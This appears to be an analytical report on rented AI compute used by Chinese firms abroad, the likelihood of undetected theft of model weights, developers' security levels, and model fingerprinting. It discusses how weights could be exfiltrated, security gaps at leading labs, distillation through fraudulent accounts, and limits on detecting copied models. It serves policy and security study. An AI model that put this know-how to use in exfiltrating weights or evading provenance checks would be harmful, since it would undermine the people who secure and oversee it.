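Owned chips sit idle too, so a fair comparison has to apply a utilisation rate to both sides. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes an apparent glut of computing power in China after the country added at least a million AI chips in 2024, despite US controls. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute leading developers use, whoever owns it.

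The analyst also has to decide who counts as a foreign customer. BIS goes by where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. By that definition, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that rents chips in Malaysia to serve TikTok users in Europe is a Chinese customer, although its work may never reach China.

Published estimates of rented compute are in H100e, not H100e-hours. They count every chip a Chinese company can use as if the company had it all year, so they measure capacity and probably overstate use.

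### From 20 million H100e to 9 million

King starts with Epoch AI's estimate of all leading US-designed AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracts those that Chinese customers could not be renting.

| Step | H100e removed | H100e left |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold, 2022–2025 | – | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 4 million | 16 million |
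| Remove compute that cloud companies have set aside for US frontier labs | 5 million | 11 million |
| Sort the "other" owners | 2 million | 9 million |

ChinaTalk counts about 460,000 H100e in lawful sales of foreign chips to China, so roughly 3.5 million H100e of the first subtraction must belong to companies that use their chips only themselves. Meta is the obvious example, since Epoch AI describes the other four American hyperscalers as major cloud companies.

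The next 5 million covers developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which own few chips and rent almost all of their compute. King assumes that operators need three to six months to test new chips, and so includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026. Some chips in the newest ones may have been sold in early 2026, and subtracting those from a stock that ends in December 2025 would make the remainder slightly too small.

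The last 2 million appears to come from the "other" category, which covers Nvidia's customers apart from the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave. This is the least certain step, because Epoch AI has no full breakdown of those customers. Errors in the starting total also carry over directly to the result. Double-counting Oracle chips, an error Epoch AI (2026) corrected in April, would have raised the ceiling by about a million H100e.

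King's final range for Chinese use runs from 670,000 to 9 million H100e, and she thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if press reports are accurate. The 9 million is a ceiling that Chinese customers would reach only if no one else rented AI chips from these providers. King's subtractions remove unavailable compute, but they don't show how customers share the rest. Her preferred figure implies that Chinese companies rent about 7% of what is available, and that percentage comes entirely from other evidence.

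The 670,000 isn't a true floor. It comes from journalists' reports of Chinese rentals, and some reported capacity may not be running yet. It also omits deals that nobody has reported, which is the reason to expect a higher number. (It is close to Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips only by coincidence.)

King writes that rentals could already be adding more than 60% to China's compute. King seems to be comparing the 670,000 H100e rented with the 1.1 million that Chinese customers own, a figure that includes Chinese-made chips but not smuggled ones. If the median estimate of smuggled compute is added to the 1.1 million, the same rentals would add about 38%.

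### ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria used a Monte Carlo model to estimate how much compute Chinese companies use remotely abroad. He gave a range of sizes to each known cluster, the most important being a ByteDance–Oracle site in Johor. He added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects in South-East Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then scaled up the total to account for undiscovered rentals. The median estimate was 1,026,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

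Rented compute is therefore the largest of the four parts of his total for China, ahead of domestic chips (904,000), lawful imports (about 460,000) and smuggled chips (452,000). The multiplier for undiscovered rentals works like a detection rate and has the same weakness, because nobody has audited a sample of cloud companies to measure it.

An analyst can also estimate rentals from demand, which ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino put at about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the 1.8 million that Zakaria found inside China leaves 1 million for rentals, almost exactly Zakaria's figure. But a small error in the demand estimate causes a large error in the remainder. If demand were 20% lower, the remainder would fall by more than half, to about 420,000. If many chips in China sit idle, companies must be renting more than the subtraction implies.

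### Contracts, leases, power and accounts

Contracts are the best public evidence, because they name a customer and usually the number of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. AInauten's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company. Tencent also has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

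| Deal | Chips | H100e, at 2.5 per chip | H100e-hours a year if always busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 | 330 million |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | 790 million |
| Tencent and Oracle, South-East Asia | 100,000 | 250,000, if all are Blackwells | 2.2 billion |

The three deals total about 380,000 H100e, more than half of King's 670,000. The smallest is 50 times the size at which a data centre now needs a US licence to serve Chinese customers. So if the companies carry out their plans, the low end of King's range is believable, even though she relies on press reports.

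A contract shows how much capacity a customer has reserved, which can be far more than it uses. In November 2026 Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before Washington could restrict it, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. Companies that reserve chips for this reason may leave some of them idle. Contracts can also cover future capacity. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's planned capacity for five to seven years, and an analyst who counts all of it today will include buildings that don't have any servers yet.

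Leases and loans by subsidiaries can reveal customers not named in a contract. Hindustan Times reports that Singapore business filings show an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, financing Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. This financial tie is a good reason to look for a rental agreement, but the filings don't show whether Alibaba used any of Speedmatrix's chips or for how many hours.

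Electricity use comes closest to measuring chip-hours directly, because the energy used divided by the power each chip needs gives the number of chip-hours. Epoch AI lists 80,000 chips for the Super Micro case, and the servers reportedly needed 100 megawatts, which gives a rough rate of 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a data centre that used 300 gigawatt-hours in a year supplied about 240 million chip-hours, equivalent to 27,000 chips running all year. Idle chips also draw some power, so the true figure would be lower.

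Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Together, the two figures would show how heavily each site uses its chips, but not who the computing is for.

An analyst can estimate chip-hours from company accounts by dividing revenue from Chinese customers by the price per chip-hour. Tencent's Japanese contract works out at about $3.00 per chip-hour if it lasts three years and $1.80 if it lasts five. At those prices, a cloud company that earned $500 million a year from Chinese customers would be renting them between 19,000 and 31,000 chips. Most accounts don't list revenue from Chinese customers separately, and these customers may not pay ordinary prices. Tom's Hardware, citing a CNBC source, describes a proposal for the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to pay 30–50% more upfront than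 a non-Chinese company would. Using ordinary prices could therefore overstate the number of chip-hours.

Nvidia may have tightened the upper limit on future rentals. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has told its cloud partners to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese customers. The instruction was verbal, Nvidia has not confirmed it, and existing leases are exempt, so it can't lower the 9 million figure for chips sold by 2025. The instruction suggests that some partners were selling more than that share to Chinese customers. One Singapore-based group told the *Financial Times* that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

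### Hard drives carried to Malaysia

Some foreign customers travel to the data centre instead of logging in from abroad. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that AFP summarised in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

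Customs data would not show this transfer, because the servers stayed in Malaysia. Monitoring internet traffic between the two countries would not detect it either, because the engineers carried the data themselves. The most useful records would be the data centre's contract and usage logs.

An estimator should log the compute and the weights separately, as with any model trained abroad. AFP's account is good evidence that such transfers happen, but it provides almost no evidence of their total size because it gives no number of chips or hours. It also confirms only that the engineers planned to bring the models home, not that they did.

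Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law. Servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods there at the time, and the ministry said data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, though evading export controls was illegal. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese companies to follow local laws. Today a project like this would need a US licence if it were large enough (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

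The case also weakens a claim by Zakaria, who doubts that Chinese companies can do large-scale training on rented chips abroad, given the delay in sending data over long distances. Most of the data traffic during training is between chips inside the data centre, so the customer's location doesn't affect it. Moving the training data in and the finished model out takes time, but a developer only has to do it occasionally and can carry the data on drives in a suitcase.

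### The claim about Moonshot in Thailand

On 22 July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot, which had just released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3, of distilling an American model. Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

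Kratsios gave no number of chips and named no data centre. Given his position, US agencies probably had some information behind the claim, but outsiders can't test it, and its most important step is stated only as "likely". Moonshot's later behaviour is consistent with renting compute abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot held talks about clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its models to users.

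News reports have described the claim in incompatible ways. In AsiaOne's version, Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand, while The Straits Times writes only that the company "accessed" chips there. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* attributes to Kratsios the view that the chips were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. An estimator should count the first two versions as compute used abroad, and increase the number of chips in China only if the chips were smuggled there.

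### Counting the same server twice

Investigators often learn that restricted chips are missing before they learn where the chips are. An analyst may record them as smuggled, and a later investigation may find them in a South-East Asian data centre that rents them to Chinese customers. If the analyst then adds the rental without removing the earlier entry, the estimate counts the same chips twice.

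Megaspeed is the clearest example. US officials alleged that it had sent servers to sites in Malaysia and Indonesia run by Speedmatrix, where Chinese customers might have used them remotely or someone might have re-exported them to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Epoch AI's case list includes 111,000 H100e for Megaspeed, which adds about 360,000 H100e to a simple estimate of smuggling that assumes 80% accuracy and a detection rate of 24.5%. If all the chips were in fact rented out where they stood, the smuggling estimate should fall by 360,000 and the tally of known rentals should rise by at most 111,000, so the combined total should drop by at least 250,000. An analyst who added the rental without lowering the smuggling estimate would instead raise the total by 111,000.

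Thailand poses a similar problem because the hardware may appear under different company names. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites a 2024 press release that credits OBON, the reported buyer in the Super Micro case, with creating the cloud company Siam AI. Some of the same machines could therefore appear under OBON in a list of diverted servers and under Siam AI in a list of South-East Asian clouds. Siam AI denied exporting AI servers to China, in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*. Any servers that stayed in Thailand should come off the list of diverted servers, but they belong in the rental total only if Chinese customers used them.

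Serial numbers would settle many of these cases, as they did for the rack that Gigabyte traced to Shanghai. Dates matter too, because a server can be rented out first and smuggled later. If Chinese customers use a server in Johor from January to June and a smuggler then moves it to Shanghai, an analyst counting chips could count the whole server twice, once as rented and once as smuggled. Counting chip-hours instead would assign the first half of the year to rented compute and the second half to smuggled compute.

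## How likely it is that model weights have moved unseen

A file of model weights, unlike a server, can be in Johor and Shanghai at once, because copying it leaves the original in place.

### Why copying defeats accounting

Most methods for estimating unmonitored chip transfers rely on the fact that a chip arriving in one place has left another, but copying model weights leaves the original in place. A developer could track its weights with the material balance that nuclear inspectors use. If it started the year with one set, recorded no additions or removals, and ended with one set, its material unaccounted for would be zero, even if a spy had copied the file in June.

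The other methods do no better. Customs offices don't record files sent across borders over the internet, so there is no mirror gap to measure. A thief who wants the model for private use has no reason to advertise it, so there are no dealers to count. Gigabyte could trace its rack because every chip had a serial number, but copies of a file are identical unless the owner marks each one. Without those marks, investigators have to look for signs that one model was derived from another.

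Model weights also take up far less physical space than chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled, enough to fill about 58,000 eight-chip servers, while a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. If each copy were duplicated once a day, one stolen file would become more than a million in 20 days.

For a closed model, the quantity to estimate is therefore the likelihood that a first copy got out.

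The large size of a model's weight file gives its owner some protection. The American research organisation RAND assumes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems for this reason, according to its February 2026 risk report. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second. However, only the developer can watch its own network, so outsiders depend on the developer to notice and admit a theft.

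### What would count as a theft

A reasonable definition requires that someone obtained a complete set of weights, or a compressed version that still runs, without permission, and that the developer, a court or a technical comparison has confirmed it. To count as an unmonitored transfer, the copy must also have reached someone in another country.

This definition leaves out stolen research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) explains that a thief can use stolen weights at once but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) lists the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident. If a law required developers to report such incidents, confirmed cases would be a much better guide to the true number.

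As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer. However, RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Both models' weights spread online and almost certainly crossed borders. But both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither case is evidence that attackers can break into a developer's own systems.

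Several incidents in 2026 came closer to the developers' systems without meeting the definition.

| Case | What outsiders obtained | Did weights get out? | Theft from the developer's systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Full weights | Yes | No, Meta had shared them with researchers |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights | Yes | No, a customer's employee leaked them |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of an unreleased model | No | No |
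| OpenAI, September 2026 | Private code | No | No, it was a security test |
| Distillation of Claude, 2026 | The model's answers | No | No |

In the April case, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They did not reach any weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The test is evidence that outsiders could get further into OpenAI's systems than the company intended, but code and weights may have very different protection.

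A developer can count the exchanges in a distillation campaign because they pass through its own service. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). If Alibaba had held the weights, it could have run the model on its own chips, and Anthropic would have had no exchanges to count.

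The campaigns are also weak evidence against a theft. Infobae describes Anthropic's finding that Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' queries to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A company with a stolen copy of the model and enough chips to run it would have had little reason to do this. But this is not evidence against theft by an intelligence agency, which might keep a stolen copy from its own country's companies.

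### A yearly rate of theft

The simplest way to turn a history of thefts into a likelihood is to assume that they occur at a constant average rate, independently of one another:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

P is the probability of at least one theft, λ is the average number of thefts per company per year, and T is the number of company-years, where one company observed for one year counts as one. The formula comes from dividing a year into many short periods, each with the same small chance of a theft, and multiplying the chances that nothing happens in each period. If λ is 0.05, a company has about a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and a group of companies has a 63% chance of at least one theft over 20 company-years.

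Nobody knows λ, and a record with no thefts doesn't mean that it is zero. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which an empty record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. That requires e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

upper limit on λ = 3 ÷ T

Suppose five developers have each guarded valuable weights for four years, and nobody has confirmed a theft. That makes 20 company-years, so the limit is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 thefts per company per year.

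This assumes that every theft would have been detected. If only a share q of thefts is detected, detected thefts occur at the rate λ × q, and the limit on λ becomes 3 ÷ (q × T). If q is a quarter, the limit rises to 0.60.

| Share of thefts that come to light | Upper limit on yearly rate per company | Chance that a given company loses weights in a year, at that rate | Chance that at least one of five companies does |
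|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 14% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 26% | 78% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 45% | 95% |
| 10% | 1.50 | 78% | More than 99% |

Unlike the bounds on smuggled chips, these limits can be wrong even if every assumption holds, because the lack of recorded thefts could be luck. They are also higher than best estimates of the theft rate. If every theft came to light, an analyst who started by treating all rates as equally plausible would expect 0.05 thefts per company-year, a third of the limit. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, halves that to 0.025. With no events to count, the best estimate depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumption.

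The detection rate matters more. A quarter is close to what Epoch AI assumes for chips, but copying a file need not involve invoices or middlemen, so the rate for weights could easily be much lower.

Detection also takes time. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. If a theft takes two years to discover, the last two years of each company's record provide no evidence of whether one occurred. That leaves 10 of the 20 company-years and doubles the limit from 0.60 to 1.20.

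The definition also affects the result. If an analyst counted the Meta and Mistral leaks, and both fell within the 20 company-years, the upper limit assuming full detection would be about 0.31 instead of 0.15. Counting them would be right for someone who wants to know how often weights get out by any route, but wrong for a developer that never gives its weights to outsiders.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. According to the blog's summary of Anthropic's August report, theft is likely to become harder to prevent because developers are adding data centres whose operators vary in their security, AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences, and each new barrier to distillation makes stealing the weights more attractive. If this is right, the lack of known thefts from 2023 to 2026 is a poor guide to 2027. Waiting for more data would not help much either, because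 even with perfect detection it would take 300 company-years without a theft to bring the limit down to 1% a year.

### Attackers and security levels

Because analysts can learn so little from the record of thefts, they also assess how capable attackers are and how well each developer could resist them. The most widely used scheme for this is RAND's, which divides attacking operations into five levels of capacity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these levels.

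| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hacker |
| 3 | Ten professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal group |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-backed group |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | A top state's highest-priority operation |

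Level 3 also includes insiders, who have fewer resources but already have access. The most capable countries can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5.

Each of the five security levels corresponds to a level of attacker. For example, a developer at security level 3 can "likely thwart" a level 3 operation. RAND lists the minimum protections each level requires but does not define "likely" as a percentage, so a security level alone does not give the probability that an attack would succeed.

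To get one, an analyst needs two more numbers:

λ = serious attempts per year × chance that each succeeds

Suppose a developer at level 3 faces an average of one level 4 operation a year, with attempts occurring at random and independently. Its security level is little help in predicting the outcome, because level 3 protections are not meant to stop such an attacker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the developer has about a 10% chance of losing its weights within a year. If each has an 80% chance, the yearly risk is about 55%. RAND gives neither the number of attempts nor the overall chance of success. Its scheme is still useful because analysts who use it must specify which attacker their estimate concerns. A single yearly rate for "theft" combines attacks by criminals, which current protections may well stop, with attacks by intelligence agencies, which they may not.

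### What companies report about their security

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its current level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on the company's own scale. The February 2026 risk report describes ASL-3 as protection against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. ASL-3 does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

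ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's level 3, though the two are easy to confuse. RAND's level covers insiders, including senior researchers, so Anthropic, by its own description, falls short of it in at least that respect.

The most direct assessment so far came on 4 December 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But the report is consistent with Anthropic's own statement in August that no leading developer could stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, also said on the record that neither is fully at level 3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise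 Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it uses several layers of protection and treats model security as one of its main priorities, while Anthropic said that countering state-backed attackers would take more investment. Neither reply, as reported there, gives a different level. The assessment concerns vulnerability rather than theft, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that the *Financial Times* report contains no evidence that anyone has stolen either company's models.

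Google publishes the security levels it recommends, which it has not necessarily reached. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google's standard for models that could be dangerous if misused is "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to accept a lower level if other developers apply that level to similar models. If every developer used this test, all of them could pass it with inadequate security.

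| Developer | Source of the claim | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own risk reports, 2026 | Most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Unnamed sources, December 2026 | At or just below RAND level 3 |
| Google | Its own framework, April 2026 | Recommends "2+" for misuse risks, with exceptions |

Outsiders can check very little about how well model weights are protected. Anthropic's August report lists ten protections for its weights but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also has redactions, partly to avoid helping attackers. That reason is sensible, but it leaves estimators to either trust the stated level of security or widen the range of their estimate.

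### Can expert judgement replace a frequency?

RAND's levels come largely from interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at AI companies and six government security officials. The experts rated 38 ways of obtaining weights on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each level of attacker. These scores are not probabilities of theft, because an attempt counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. The scores also apply to the most capable attacker at each level and to a target with only basic security.

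The best reason to trust the experts is that some of them know about attacks that never became public. Many of the national security specialists said this was true of the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of. A frequency based on public cases would therefore be too low, and a good expert's estimate should be more accurate in this respect.

However, the experts agreed most about the weaker attackers and least about levels 4 and 5, where their judgement matters most. Much of the agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND showed experts its draft scores and asked for corrections. Most experts commented on only a minority of the scores, and people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, so the 32 interviews should not be counted as 32 independent estimates.

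For their study of research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty experts whether each kind of attack was feasible, then combined the yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. The score reflects how many experts think an attack is feasible, not how likely they think it is to succeed. If all twenty thought an attack had a 60% chance of working, they might all answer yes, which would give it the highest score.

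Forecasts in other fields suggest that experts can be too confident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Security specialists may do better with common attacks, because they soon learn whether they were right, but they rarely get that feedback about state espionage.

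An analyst can at least compare experts' estimates with the absence of confirmed thefts. Suppose one expert puts the yearly rate of theft at 0.30 per company and another at 0.05. If every theft comes to light, the first rate implies an average of six confirmed thefts in 20 company-years and about a 0.25% chance of none. The second implies an average of one and a 37% chance of none. A record with no thefts would therefore be about 150 times as likely under the second expert's estimate.

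If only a quarter of thefts come to light, the chance of an empty record is 22% on the first expert's estimate and 78% on the second's, a ratio of only 3.5 to 1 in the second expert's favour. An analyst with good reason to trust the first expert could reasonably continue to do so. Expert judgement can't substitute for a frequency here, because the record is too weak to show which experts are well calibrated. Expert judgement is more useful for ranking attackers and for setting a range for the chance of success.

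Developers already hire teams to attack their systems. If they published how many of these tests they had run, at what level of attacker, and how many reached the weights, outsiders could use a measured success rate instead of a judged one. That rate would be better evidence, though still imperfect because hired teams have rules and limited budgets. Researchers could also ask the experts to predict the test results first, then rely more on those who predicted well. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method of this kind, which scores experts on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

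### Open models and download counts

None of this applies to open models, whose weights certainly cross borders. How widely and where people use them is uncertain, and the most obvious evidence is the number of downloads.

Hugging Face, an American company that runs the largest site for sharing open models, displays a download count for each model, normally for the last 30 days. For most models, it counts requests for a small configuration file rather than completed downloads of the weights. Developers split large models into many files, so counting each one would inflate the total. But the count also rises when someone reads only the configuration file, or when a program that already has the weights checks whether that file has changed.

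Automated downloads can far outnumber human ones. If a company's testing software downloads a model 100 times a day, it adds 36,500 downloads a year but no new users. Small models that programmers use in tests can therefore look far more popular than large ones that people talk to.

Mirrors, other sites that host copies of the same files, make the count too low, because a mirror can fetch a model from Hugging Face once and pass it to thousands of people. Hugging Face has been hard to reach from mainland China since 2023, so developers there often use a mirror or ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. Users also publish compressed versions under their own names, each with a separate count, and companies share copies internally.

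Suppose a model has a million recorded downloads, but 900,000 come from automated tests and the other 100,000 each come from a different person outside China. A mirror has also supplied the model to 300,000 people in China. The model then has 400,000 users, three quarters of them in China. The public download count is two and a half times the number of users and includes none of the users in China.

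Studies of downloads "by country" usually sort models by where the developer is based, not by where the downloader is. The largest, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025), covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. In the final year, new Chinese models received about 17% of downloads, compared with an American share of just under 16%. The researcher Nathan Lambert also found Chinese open models overtaking American ones in 2025. He used Hugging Face data too, so any distortion in its counts could affect both results.

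These figures are more informative about transfers out of China than they first appear. Few people in mainland China can reach Hugging Face directly, so most of the recorded downloads of Chinese models probably went to machines in other countries. The figures are almost no use for estimating transfers into China, which go largely through mirrors and ModelScope.

Hugging Face's server logs would help, since they contain the network address behind each request, but an address gives the location of the machine rather than the person. If a developer in Beijing downloads an American model to a rented server in Singapore, the log will record a download in Singapore, even though the developer is in China and later copies may be too.

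## What a model's own traits reveal about its origin

Download logs show that someone requested a file, but not what they did with it. If a developer builds a new model from a copy and releases it, investigators can examine the new model for signs of its ancestry. A model fingerprint is a measurable trait that a model's descendants tend to keep and unrelated models tend to lack.

Models have fingerprints because training starts from random numbers. Two developers who train separately will almost never arrive at the same weights, while a developer who continues training from another's weights usually changes them only a little. But a resemblance proves little unless the analyst knows how often unrelated models look equally alike. A true match shows that one model descends from another, but not when the weights moved, whether they crossed a border or whether anyone stole them.

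### Comparing parameters

In the best-known case, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed in July 2025 that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a model from another Chinese company, Alibaba. Pangu is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each word, while Qwen-2.5 14B uses all of them. A developer can turn a model like Qwen into a mixture of experts by copying parts of it several times and training it further, which engineers call upcycling.

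Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out the evidence. Their test requires the full parameters of both models. Each layer of a language model contains four attention matrices, large tables of numbers that help determine how words in a text affect one another. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of all its numbers. This gives one value per layer, and the values together form a curve from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves, stretched the shorter one if the models had different numbers of layers, and calculated:

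ρ = correlation between model A's curve and model B's curve

For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations for the four matrices were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves were also nearly identical in several cases where developers had openly fine-tuned one model from another, and very similar in one documented case of upcycling.

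These results are suggestive, but Yoon and colleagues give no false-positive rate. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, and even if the other 65 were all unrelated and independent, and none scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 5%. Correlations also reached 0.9 within Alibaba's own Qwen family, whose models share methods but not necessarily weights. That is not far below the 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen.

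Part of the argument is also circular. Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Yoon and colleagues cite Pangu's match with Qwen as proof that their fingerprint survives that much further training. The match proves this only if Pangu started from Qwen, which is the point in dispute.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July 2025 that its Pangu model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found a copyright notice for Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's released code. According to zhangxinyue (2025), Huawei responded that it strictly followed open-source licences. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some code, but a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without copying the model's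 weights.

The Decoder notes that the analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, but anyone can repeat the calculation because both companies had released their weights. Huawei could answer the claim much better with training logs and early versions of the model than with a denial. Even if the claim is true, this was not an unmonitored transfer as defined here, since both companies are Chinese.

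Other tests compare models' internal activity, the numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a text. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* how easily these tests produce false matches. They first applied a common similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, to two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers. The sets scored 0.976, which a statistical correction reduced to 0.001.

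Even with the correction, seven models with no known common ancestor had pairwise scores between 0.61 and 0.80. Under an established test, scores below 0.5 indicate that models are unrelated, so none of these pairs would have been classed as unrelated. One small Qwen model was slightly closer to a model from an earlier generation (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674). When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore makes separate models more alike, probably because developers use similar data for similar tasks.

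### Comparing outputs

Investigators often can't get a suspect model's parameters, but they can ask it questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might suspect copying when two pupils give the same unusual wrong answers.

Their method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions. It keeps those that the original model gets wrong in the same way when the options appear in a different order, and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in that way. The 40 best questions become the fingerprint. The investigator puts each one to the suspect with the options in four different orders, which gives 160 answers:

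score = answers that match the original model's choice ÷ 160

Building the fingerprint requires the original model's scores for each option, but testing a suspect model requires only its text output. In one illustration, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model matched the original's choice on 39 of the 40 questions, compared with 10 for a separately trained model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 56 public models in seven family groups. They compared 14 originals with every other model, which made 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the method caught 87.8% of related ones. That 1% is only six or seven pairs, so the true false-positive rate could easily be half or double. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models a state would most want to steal have. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that nobody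 had altered the suspect model to evade the test, and they warn against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

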